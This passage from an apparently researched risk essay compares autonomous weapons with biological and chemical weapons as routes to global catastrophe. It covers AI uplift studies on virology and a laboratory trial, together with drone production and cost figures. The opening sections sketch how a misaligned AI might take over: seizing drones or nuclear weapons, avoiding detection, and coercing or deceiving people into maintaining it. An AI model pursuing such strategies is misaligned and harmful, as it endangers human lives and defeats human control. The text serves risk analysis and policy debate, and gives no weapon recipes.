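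This reasonably answers the problem of the last survivors, because an AI could search for them for centuries. It does not explain how the AI would gain control, and an army of autonomous weapons might matter most at that stage. An AI that relied on human killers would also have to replace them with machines before it could kill the last of those killers.

### Separate armies, repairs and alternatives to drones

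No single network commands the world's weapons. The American, Chinese and Russian armed forces have separate chains of command and buy equipment from many suppliers. An AI that seized one country's drones would still have to fight everyone else, including states with nuclear weapons. The robot army Turchin describes, which turns on civilians everywhere, would require either a worldwide system or the same failure in several systems at once.

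Amodei thinks a shared failure is possible because AI companies use similar training methods, and many products may come from very few underlying models. A flaw in one of these models could appear in the weapons of several countries, or in the systems meant to defend against them. Buying from five suppliers would offer little protection if all five had adapted the same model. But rival powers have a strong motive not to depend on each other's software, and even identical flaws would not automatically make machines in different armies work together.

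Repairs are a harder obstacle. Drones need batteries, spare parts and ammunition, which depend on mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations. An AI might defeat an army with the drones already in service, but it could not fight for years without replacements. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to operate, which might fall below 1 dollar with mass production. Even at that price, robots would have to do a very wide range of work before they could maintain themselves, and Forethought accepts that this would take major technical progress. Until then, an AI that killed everyone would soon disable itself. It could avoid this by keeping people alive and using payment, deception or force to make them work, so the need for repairs is a much better argument against early extinction than against a takeover.

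An AI that could overcome all these obstacles may not need drones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Turchin and Denkenberger cite, expected an AI to avoid building an army because people would notice it. He thought it would more likely seize existing nuclear weapons or make something small and sophisticated. Amodei questions whether it would need a physical presence, since people already carry out orders from employers they have never met. A ban on autonomous weapons would remove only one of several options for an AI this capable.

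Autonomous weapons make more difference if the AI is less capable. Without them, it would have to persuade thousands of soldiers or build its own force in secret. If a government had already replaced those soldiers with robots, one stolen password or unlawful order might be enough to take control of them. An AI, or a general using one, could then take over a country with far less ability than it would need to defeat a human army.

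## The case for putting biological and chemical weapons first

An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible might do better with a disease than with drones. Turchin suggested in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that biological weapons might cost thousands of times less than enough drones to kill everyone. He estimated that the drones would cost 300 billion dollars, a thousandth of which is 300 million. Aum Shinrikyo, which failed to make biological weapons, had about three times that much by Kallenborn's estimate. Turchin gave no calculation for the ratio, but if it is even roughly right, causing a global catastrophe would cost far more with autonomous weapons than with biological ones.

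### A weapon that multiplies by itself

A contagious disease spreads without further effort by the attacker. If every infected person infected two others, the twentieth round of infection would add about a million cases, and the thirty-third would add more cases than there are people alive. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people become immune or avoid one another. Even so, drones can't multiply this way, because somebody has to build, store and launch every one.

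A small group with a contagious agent would therefore avoid most of the obstacles that limit swarms. It would need no drone factories or delivery fleets and would not have to keep fighting after the first day. Travellers might carry the disease to other continents before anyone realised there had been an attack.

Natural diseases show how deadly a biological weapon could be. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people and that smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many during the twentieth century. The Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 100 million people, a threshold a hundred times higher than that of Maas and colleagues, so even the 1918 pandemic might not qualify.

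Few people have both the wish to cause such a disaster and the skill to do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Amodei's fear that AI will give malicious people of average ability the expertise they lack. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told the same publication that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Amodei's argument does not depend on there being many people who do, because a contagious agent released once could spread around the world.

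None of this applies to anthrax or other agents that rarely pass from person to person, since the attacker would have to expose every victim.

### The limits of chemical weapons

A chemical agent thins out and breaks down after release, so the attacker needs a second load to poison a second city. As with drones, the number of deaths depends on how much the attacker can make and deliver.

For a state with an air force, that limit can still be very high. The biologist Meselson wrote in *Controlling Biological and Chemical Weapons* that, in favourable weather, one large bomber carrying nerve gas could kill most unprotected people in an area the size of the zone of heavy casualties at Hiroshima. In the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), fourteen experts thought that an attack by about fifteen bombers on a city of 7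 to 10 million people might kill as many as half of them if most were outdoors and unprotected. That would be 3.5 to 5 million deaths, several times the threshold Maas and colleagues set for a global catastrophe, though in only one city.

Nothing close to this has happened. Armies used more than 120,000 tons of chemical agents in the First World War, according to the UN experts. The usual estimate is that gas killed roughly 90,000 people, fewer than one per ton. Most of those agents were much weaker than later nerve agents, and soldiers learned to wear masks. States continued to use chemical weapons in several regional wars after 1945, as *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* describes.

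The best-known case outside a war is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about a dozen people and injuring many more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that a single attack by the group caused the vast majority of terrorism injuries in Japan over several decades. The cult was wealthy and attacked one of the most crowded places on Earth, but the death toll was still tens of thousands of times too small to count as a global catastrophe.

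The table sets these chemical attacks beside the biological events that Millett and Snyder-Beattie list.

| Event | Agent | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, twentieth century | Contagious, natural | perhaps 500 million |
| Influenza of 1918 | Contagious, natural | more than 50 million |
| Gas in the First World War | Chemical | roughly 90,000 |
| Worst outbreak from Japanese attacks on China | Contagious, deliberate | about 30,000 |
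| Suspected accidental or deliberate release of anthrax | Barely contagious | at least 66 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical | about a dozen |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Barely contagious | 5 |

Natural diseases have killed thousands of times more people than any deliberate release. People who put biological weapons first expect technology to close this gap. Sceptics think the gap shows how hard it is to turn a disease into a weapon.

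### The cost figures from 1969

According to 1969 figures cited by Maas and colleagues, causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre cost 1 dollar with biological weapons, 600 dollars with chemical weapons, and more with nuclear or conventional weapons.

The figures cannot be compared directly with Aguirre's 400 dollars per death from drones, because they are given per square kilometre. The same attack would harm far more people in a square kilometre of central Tokyo than in one of farmland. The figures also count casualties, which include injuries as well as deaths.

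The UN experts who reported that year were also much less precise, writing that nobody could estimate the cost of these weapons exactly and that comparing the effectiveness of different classes of weapons was often futile. They denied that chemical and biological weapons were a cheap substitute for other arms. One plant complex for sarin munitions would cost about 150 million dollars, not counting running expenses. A state would also need test grounds, storage and aircraft, and would have to keep paying for its conventional forces.

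UN Secretary-General U Thant had given a more alarming view in 1968, writing that small laboratories could make such weapons cheaply, quickly and in secret. The experts he then appointed agreed that any country could acquire a limited capability. The two views are compatible if the agent is cheap but the arsenal an army needs around it is expensive. A group that wants to start one epidemic does not need that arsenal. The figure of 1 dollar may therefore be least misleading for the attackers who worry people most, although it does not show whether they could make a working agent.

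Since 1969 biotechnology has become far cheaper, medicine has improved and small armed drones have appeared, so even the ratios between the four figures may be wrong. The experts also estimated that shelters, warning systems and medical supplies would cost a developed country of 100 to 200 million people more than 15 to 25 billion dollars, or at least 125 to 150 dollars a person, with no guarantee of full protection. Protecting a whole population in advance is still difficult, because the defender does not know which agent to expect.

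### What AI adds on a computer

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a dangerous task. Measured uplift depends heavily on whether the person does the task on a computer or in a laboratory.

AI models now do very well on computer-based tests of virology. The non-profit SecureBio and its partners wrote 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent by 2026.

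Novices who could consult a model scored 28 percent on the same test, better than unaided experts but only about half as well as the models working alone. A novice may not know what to ask, or may reject a correct answer, so a model's own score can greatly exaggerate how much it helps the person using it.

The novices' results come from research at the company Scale AI. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, names Chen Bo Calvin Zhang as the study's lead author. Across eight sets of computer tasks, novices who used AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The same review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the replies. If so, the most worrying users may be disaffected students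 and junior technicians.

### What AI adds in a laboratory

The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters for dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

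Participants worked on five separate tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and could try every task as often as they liked. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

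| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Completion of the core tasks that the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is stronger evidence against the dramatic improvement they had planned for than against a moderate one.

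The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

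Even so, the participants with AI came to see it as less useful during the trial, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This fits the idea that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing and that is hard to get from written instructions.

Bad advice from the models was an obstacle, as was a lack of tacit knowledge. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the conversations and also found frequent bad advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models could correct most of the wrong answers within a few years, but they would help much less with poor manual skills. If bad advice caused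 most of the failures, a result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to later models.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in that the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. It was harder in that participants could study only during sessions and had just four hours of training in using AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by AI companies, was one of the trial's two funders and advised on its design but had no authority over it. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026.

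### How AI companies set their thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reported. Being unable to rule out such help is a lower standard than having evidence of it. The laboratory trial is compatible with the companies' position, since it neither proved nor excluded a 1.4-fold effect.

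OpenAI's safety framework of that year sets a lower threshold for models that give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and a higher one for models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The lower threshold concerns how many people could carry out an attack, and the higher one concerns how bad an attack could be. The trial of novices is evidence only about the lower threshold, because a model that is useless to a beginner in the lab could still save an experienced scientist months of work.

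The concern also extends to AI agents acting on their own. AI agents have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project by itself or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism.

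An early warning about chemical weapons came in 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported that software meant for finding medicines could also propose large numbers of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The team did not make any of the molecules. The experiment showed that AI could suggest new poisons, but a shortage of poisons had never limited the size of chemical attacks.

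### Why an attack might still fail

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes the main practical objection. If a plan has seven steps that must all work, and each has an even chance of success, it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. She argues that AI can speed up reading and planning, but that much of the remaining work needs materials, equipment and skills that take years to acquire.

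Her arithmetic also shows why a small uplift at every step could matter more than a larger one limited to the easiest steps. Raising the chance of success at two of the seven steps from 50 to 80 percent would lift the chance of completing all seven from 0.8 to 2 percent. If AI instead multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.42, the trial's estimate, the overall chance would rise to about 9 percent. At 0.74, the bottom of the trial's interval, it would fall to 0.1 percent. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows the true chances and real attackers can repeat a failed step.

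Would-be attackers have often lacked expertise. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME that this was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that counted 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, including hoaxes and threats. Only one, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone.

States have been better at making biological weapons than at killing people with them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list eleven countries with known or probable programmes during the twentieth century. Historians recorded 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000, and the Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each. The Soviet Union went further than most states and developed agents more dangerous than those found in nature, but it never used them in a large war. The small death tolls are therefore not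 proof of technical failure, because some of the governments that held back could have done more harm.

One reason for that restraint is that a disease may spread back to the country that released it. The United Nations experts warned that the attacker would be in as much danger as the victim, whatever precautions it took. A government could try to vaccinate its own population first, but rivals would probably notice a campaign of that size. Turchin expected superpowers to rely less on biological weapons for this reason, which would leave such weapons mainly to people who want to kill everyone.

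Such people are rare, but they exist. Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, although ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it planned to spare its own members. The group R.I.S.E. wanted to protect nature by killing most of humanity with disease. The fear of infecting themselves therefore deters attackers with the best laboratories but has little effect on those with the worst. The case for putting biology first is strongest if AI can give poorly equipped attackers some of the abilities of well-equipped ones.

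### Extinction by disease and mirror life

To kill everyone, a disease would have to reach remote communities, kill even people with rare genetic resistance, and outpace doctors' efforts to stop it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept these objections and add an evolutionary one. A germ that kills its victims quickly may have less time to spread, so natural selection often works against diseases that are both extremely deadly and extremely contagious.

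They reply that several of the worst properties already exist in separate diseases. Untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, while the influenza of 1918 reached nearly every human community. An engineer might combine properties that evolution tends to keep apart. Disease has also wiped out a species of rat on Christmas Island, and European diseases killed about 98 percent of the Western Abenaki people in North America. The same death rate worldwide would leave some 160 million people alive, so this example is better evidence for collapse than for extinction.

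The central dispute about engineered pandemics is whether anyone could build such a disease. Scientists have already made some viruses more transmissible or more lethal in controversial experiments. More recently, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses, Hindustan Times reported. These viruses infect only bacteria. Designing a virus that spreads among people, kills most of them and defeats vaccines would be much harder, and the designer could not learn whether it worked without an outbreak.

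Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to put numbers on the danger in two ways that do not depend on opinion surveys. One begins with research on viruses that could cause a pandemic. They estimate that this research has a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of starting one each year, by accident or misuse. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or permanent collapse:

0.016% to 0.8% × 1/10,000 = 0.016 to 0.8 in a million per year

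The other calculation extrapolates from past attacks. Among terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons, those that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If that pattern held for even the largest attacks, about 14 in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. If there were one attack a year, and a disaster of that size had a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk would be 1.4 in a million per year. Participants in an informal survey in 2008 put the risk more than a hundred times higher.

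These results are too uncertain to rank biological weapons against drones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that the factor of one in 10,000 is somewhat arbitrary, and the second calculation extrapolates from attacks with a handful of victims to one that kills most of humanity. Terrorists have never carried out a large-scale contagious attack against which to test that extrapolation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also point out that past attacks cannot reflect future technology, so the estimates may be too low. The estimates could also be too high if vaccines and disease surveillance improve.

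Mirror life is even more speculative, because nobody has made it yet. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In 2024, scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that natural predators might not control it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. Others doubt that it could find enough usable food among ordinary molecules, or that anyone will be able to build one soon. If the warnings are right, mirror life would not have the main weakness of an ordinary pandemic, which must pass from person to person to reach survivors.

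### Drones as carriers

A single attack could also combine autonomous weapons with biological or chemical ones. According to Maas and colleagues, Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek have suggested that drone swarms could deliver chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Maas and colleagues think such an attack would probably still fall short of a global catastrophe, but that this depends on the potency of what the drones carry.

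Drones would help a good deal in a chemical attack, because they might reach places that a terrorist could not enter, and a larger fleet could carry more of the agent. But the number of deaths would still rise only with the number of loads. A highly contagious agent could spread from the first few infections, and an infected traveller could carry it much farther than a small drone can fly, so the attacker would gain little from sending a thousand drones.

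Autonomy adds even less. A human-piloted drone or an ordinary aircraft can carry the same load, and the attacker does not need software that recognises individual people if the agent harms everyone it reaches. A ban on autonomous weapons would not close a legal gap here either, because the treaties of 1972 and 1993 already prohibit biological and chemical weapons however they are delivered. A drone loaded with nerve agent is therefore illegal even if a person steers it all the way.

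## How many armed drones can be built, and how soon

By 2025 Ukraine's armed forces were receiving about 2,000 small attack drones every six hours, as many as Janes had expected the whole world to buy in a decade. The shortage of drones, once one of the main reasons to doubt that autonomous weapons could kill a million people, has largely disappeared. Threatening everyone alive would take billions of drones, and no country has come close to that number.

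### What four countries make

Most attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and flies the drone and its explosive into a target. Few FPV drones are autonomous weapons, because a person normally picks the target. Total drone counts also include many aircraft that only watch or carry supplies.

Ukraine made 800,000 military drones of all kinds in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The best figure for armed drones alone comes from the defence minister, quoted in Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). The forces expected to receive 3 million FPV drones that year, almost two and a half times the number for 2024, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024. Most of them came from Ukrainian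 factories.

The figures for 2026 are less certain. The government planned to make 7 million drones of all kinds. Independent analysts expected 5 to 6 million, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, put FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

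Official figures from October leave Ukraine's drone output unclear. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports a jump in production, but the ministry was counting contracts and deliveries, and deliveries rose to 3.7 times their earlier level, an increase of 270 percent. Contracts for FPV drones were only 54 percent above the 2025 total, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Міноборони* (2026). The state procurement agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025, so the two growth rates would imply 3.7 million drones ordered and 8.9 million delivered. The delivery figure may be higher because the ministry compared deliveries with only part of 2025, or because it included drones ordered the year before.

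Officials also tend to quote how many drones factories could make. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) gives a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year, although the forces had received only 3 million in the previous year. President Zelensky said the country "produces" 10 million drones a year and would reach 20 million, but TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* treats his claim as one about capacity.

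Most figures for Russian production come from Ukraine. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) says this was 3 million more than in 2025, which implies roughly 4 million that year. But TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of only 1.2 to 1.8 million Russian drones a year. Ukraine's count of the Russian drones it has hit gives a minimum that is compatible with either estimate. Its forces hit 408,000 between January and 22 October, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026).

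| Country and type | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, all military drones | 2.2 million | at least 4 million | 7 million planned |
| Ukraine, FPV drones | about 1.2 million received | 3 million received | 8 to 9 million (Firsov's estimate) |
| Russia, FPV drones | no comparable figure | about 4 million implied | 7.3 million planned |
| China, mostly civilian drones | about 2 million a year | same estimate | same estimate |
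| United States, combat drones | about 100,000 a year | same estimate | same estimate |

The Chinese and American figures, from TechRadar and Euromaidan Press respectively, are annual estimates not tied to a particular year. The Chinese figure looks low, since buyers worldwide acquired about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, and Ukraine alone imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024. The American figure shows that a country's wealth is a poor guide to its current output. Under its Drone Dominance programme, the Pentagon ordered an additional 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company, fewer than Ukraine's forces received every four hours, on average, in 2025.

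Russia also makes Shahed-type drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres to attack cities and power stations. Mesazhi's *Kievi* reports that Syrskyi put production at 404 a day, which is about 147,000 a year. These larger drones can kill several people at once, but Russia makes far fewer of them than FPV drones.

### What is left of the production argument

Maas and colleagues relied on a Janes forecast that probably counted large military aircraft and missed the small drones that Ukraine began building from consumer parts. They thought supply would fall short "in the next decade or so, and possibly beyond" unless governments had a strong reason to build more, and the war in Ukraine was such a reason.

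At the success rate Aguirre assumed, 2 million drones would kill a million people. Ukraine's forces received more than 2 million in 2025, but the success rate in the war has been much lower. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that drones killed or seriously wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers between January and mid-November 2026, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). If Ukraine was building drones at the planned rate of 7 million a year, it made about 19 for each of those casualties, and more for each death. But many of these drones were used for surveillance or against vehicles, and soldiers in trenches are harder to kill than unprepared civilians.

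At 20 drones per death, killing a million people would take 20 million drones, or about three years of Ukraine's planned output. At 100 drones per death, it would take about 14 years of that output. Production therefore no longer rules out a catastrophe on that scale, although the attacker would still need a motive, software to replace the pilots and a way to deliver the drones.

### Prices and Chinese parts

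The prices Ukraine pays support the other half of Maas and colleagues' argument, that drones are an expensive way to kill large numbers of people. The table shows the average price per item in three sets of purchases, converted at 42 hryvnias to the dollar. The figures come from *Game of drones* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW; Censor.NET's *Half million drones for front* (2026); and Компьютерное Обозрение's *За рік військові отримали понад мільйон дронів через DOT-Chain Defence* (2026).

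| Purchases | Items | Total cost | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| State contracts, 2024 | 1.6 million | 114 billion hryvnias | $1,700 |
| Online marketplace for army units, early 2026 | 485,000 | 31.4 billion hryvnias | $1,500 |
| The same marketplace, year to August 2026 | over 1.2 million | 69.2 billion hryvnias | under $1,400 |

A basic FPV drone probably costs less than these averages, which include more expensive types of drone and, in the marketplace totals, some other equipment. Even so, 1,400 dollars is 14 times Aguirre's guess of 100 dollars. With his other assumptions unchanged, the cost per death rises from 400 to 5,600 dollars, many times the cost per death of a nuclear strike on a city.

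The low prices depend heavily on China. OSW found that 98 percent of the drones weighing up to 7 kilograms that Ukraine imported in 2024 were Chinese. For drones above 25 kilograms, the share was only 9.5 percent. Ukrainian factories also rely on Chinese motors, batteries, electronics and cameras. About 90 percent of the optical fibre sold for drones comes from China. The fibre unwinds behind a drone and carries its video and control signals, so jamming cannot cut the connection.

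China could in principle halt much of this production. OSW considered that unlikely, because Ukraine buys many of the goods through other countries. Polish drone exports to Ukraine, for example, grew from 139 million euros in 2023 to 482 million in 2024. A Chinese embargo on Ukraine alone would therefore have limited effect. Any country other than China that tried to build billions of drones would be more vulnerable, because its orders would be too large to hide among other customers' purchases.

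### How prices fall as production grows

Factories usually get cheaper as they gain experience. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, in which the price falls by the same percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin used a standard calculator that predicted a sevenfold fall in cost for a thousandfold rise in production. A thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten doublings, so this works out at about 18 percent per doubling:

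new price = old price × 0.82 ^ (number of doublings)

Turchin started from a bulk price of just under 10 dollars for the cheapest toy drones and arrived at about 1.30 dollars. But a toy has no explosive, little range and no software for finding people. Ukraine, by contrast, pays 1,400 dollars for a military drone, and it made about 7 million of them from 2023 to 2025. If that total grew a thousandfold, to 7 billion, the price would fall to about 200 dollars. At the same rate, the price would reach Aguirre's 100 dollars only after factories had made roughly 80 billion drones.

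So far, actual prices are a poor test of the curve. Ukraine's cumulative output rose from 3 million drones at the end of 2024 to 7 million a year later, which should have lowered the price by about 21 percent. The average in the table fell by about 19 percent between the 2024 contracts and the latest marketplace figure. The close match may well be a coincidence, because the army bought a different mix of equipment each time, and the marketplace average was higher in early 2026 than over the full year.

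Some drone prices have risen. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026) says the government had to adjust the value of contracts for fibre-optic drones because optical fibre was rapidly becoming more expensive. A headline in 24 Kanal's *Росія планує виробити понад 7 мільйонів FPV-дронів у 2026 році* (2026) says drone prices had doubled and refers to fibre-optic drones. A sudden rise in orders can make a scarce part more expensive even as learning makes assembly cheaper.

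### How long it would take to build eight billion

Together, the Ukrainian and Russian plans for 2026 come to a little over 14 million drones. Rounding this up to 15 million gives a generous starting point, since no attacker controls the factories of both countries. If output stayed at that level, building one drone for each of 8 billion people would take 533 years. If output doubled every year, the total after *n* years would be:

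15 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

This passes 8 billion after about nine years. The table also shows growth of 50 percent a year, the rate TechRadar gives for Ukraine, and the time needed if each death took a hundred drones.

| Yearly growth in output | 8 billion drones (one per person) | 800 billion drones (a hundred per person) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 533 years | about 53,000 years |
| 50 percent | 14 years | 25 years |
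| 100 percent | 9 years | 16 years |

If output keeps doubling, the starting point makes little difference to the timeline. Starting from the 4 million drones that Ukraine made in 2025 adds only two years to the nine years, and needing a hundred times as many drones adds only seven. The timeline depends almost entirely on how long the doubling can last.

In the ninth year of such a build-up, factories would have to make 3.8 billion drones, about 250 times the starting output. At 200 dollars each, they would cost about 770 billion dollars. In the sixteenth year, factories would have to make about 490 billion drones, or about 60 for every person on Earth. The learning curve would by then have brought the price down to about 50 dollars each, but that year's production would still cost around 25 trillion dollars.

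These totals also count every drone ever made. Ukraine and Russia use up their drones in battle, so producing 15 million a year does not leave anyone with a stockpile of 15 million. A country preparing a single huge attack would have to store its drones for years while their batteries aged and defenders studied them. Rapid growth would reduce this problem, because if production doubled every year, about half of all the drones would come from the final year.

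Turchin wrote in 2018 that advances in manufacturing could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Even if annual output doubled every year from 15 million in 2026, factories would make only 225 million drones in total from 2026 through 2029.

### Why output may stop doubling

Growth in Ukraine's drone production has already slowed. Production rose 2.75-fold in 2024 and about 1.8-fold in 2025, and the plan for 2026 is a 1.75-fold increase. The consumer drone market gives a stronger reason to doubt that rapid growth will continue. Turchin relied on a projection that sales would double every two years, but a later forecast cited by Maas and colleagues says doubling will take about ten years.

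The supply of parts is one limit on production. A drone with four propellers needs four motors, so building 3.8 billion of them in one year would take more than 15 billion motors, as well as batteries, cameras and chips. Suppliers can expand, but they depend on mines, refineries and chip factories, which take much longer to build than an assembly workshop. Explosives need their own factories, and warhead production has to keep pace with the number of airframes. Russia's plan for 2026, for example, includes 7.8 million warheads for its various drones.

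Demand may limit drone production before the supply of parts does. OSW reports that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. A hundred brigades using 2,500 a month each would use 3 million a year. Armies may find new uses for drones, and the number of trained pilots would not limit the use of autonomous ones, but a government has little reason to order billions to fight a war. Mstyslav Banik, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, told NATO parliamentarians that his country could make 20 million drones a year if its allies supplied enough money, according to TechRadar. Money for orders seems to be the main limit on Ukraine making many more drones.

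Governments are now offering much more money for drones. Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year*, 2026). Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*, 2026).

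The largest sum is the Pentagon's request for nearly $55 billion for autonomous weapons in fiscal year 2027. Common Dreams describes this as an increase of 24,000 percent, which implies a budget of about $230 million the year before. This is the administration's request, and Congress decides how much the Pentagon may spend.

At the average Ukrainian price, 55 billion dollars would buy nearly 40 million small drones, about 400 times what American factories make in a year. The Pentagon is unlikely to spend the money that way. American companies are also building larger and more sophisticated aircraft, such as the self-flying drones that Anduril has begun to make in Ohio. A big budget for autonomous weapons may therefore produce relatively few that are cheap enough to use against individual people.

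### Factories built by robots

All these estimates assume that people build the factories. In 2025 Forethought described a possible "industrial explosion", in which industry would grow much faster because AI and robots would build more robots and factories, which would then build still more. If this worked, a shortage of workers would no longer slow production, and robots could expand the mines and chip factories along with the assembly lines.

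Turchin had suggested a limited version in 2018. He expected large robot factories to make parts of new factories, computers to take over much of the engineering, and printers to make complicated components such as engines. His example of an automated plant was Elon Musk's Gigafactory, which turns raw materials into batteries under one roof but does not make other factories.

Ukraine's drone boom shows how fast people can expand assembly when parts are available. Expanding a whole industrial economy is much harder, so the boom does not show that an industrial explosion is under way. OSW attributes much of the growth to new companies and to volunteers, many of them working in makeshift home workshops. The industry gained 41 companies in 2022 and 183 in 2024. These producers raised output very quickly using human labour and imported parts.

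How much robots could speed up drone production depends on when they can do nearly all the work themselves and how quickly they can build more robots. If a country had 10,000 robots able to build and run factories without people, and their number doubled every year, it would have about 10 million after a decade. If the number doubled every six months, it would have about 10 billion. That decade would begin only once such robots existed, and none do yet. The nine years of doubling needed for 8 billion drones would then seem much more plausible, because the industries that supply the parts could grow as fast as the factories that assemble them.

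## How well autonomous weapons work in war today

Most drones that Russia and Ukraine send into battle still need a person to find and choose the target. In some attacks, on-board software then steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. Russia has probably also used at least one type of drone that finds its own targets. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) says there is no reliable count of drones with AI guidance, but that they appear to be a small percentage of the millions deployed. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (November 2026) said autonomous weapons were not yet widely used.

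### From navigation to resupply

A drone attack involves several tasks, and software has taken over some of them much faster than others.

| Task | What some drones in service can do without a person | What people usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Follow a route without satellite signals | Plan the route or fly the drone |
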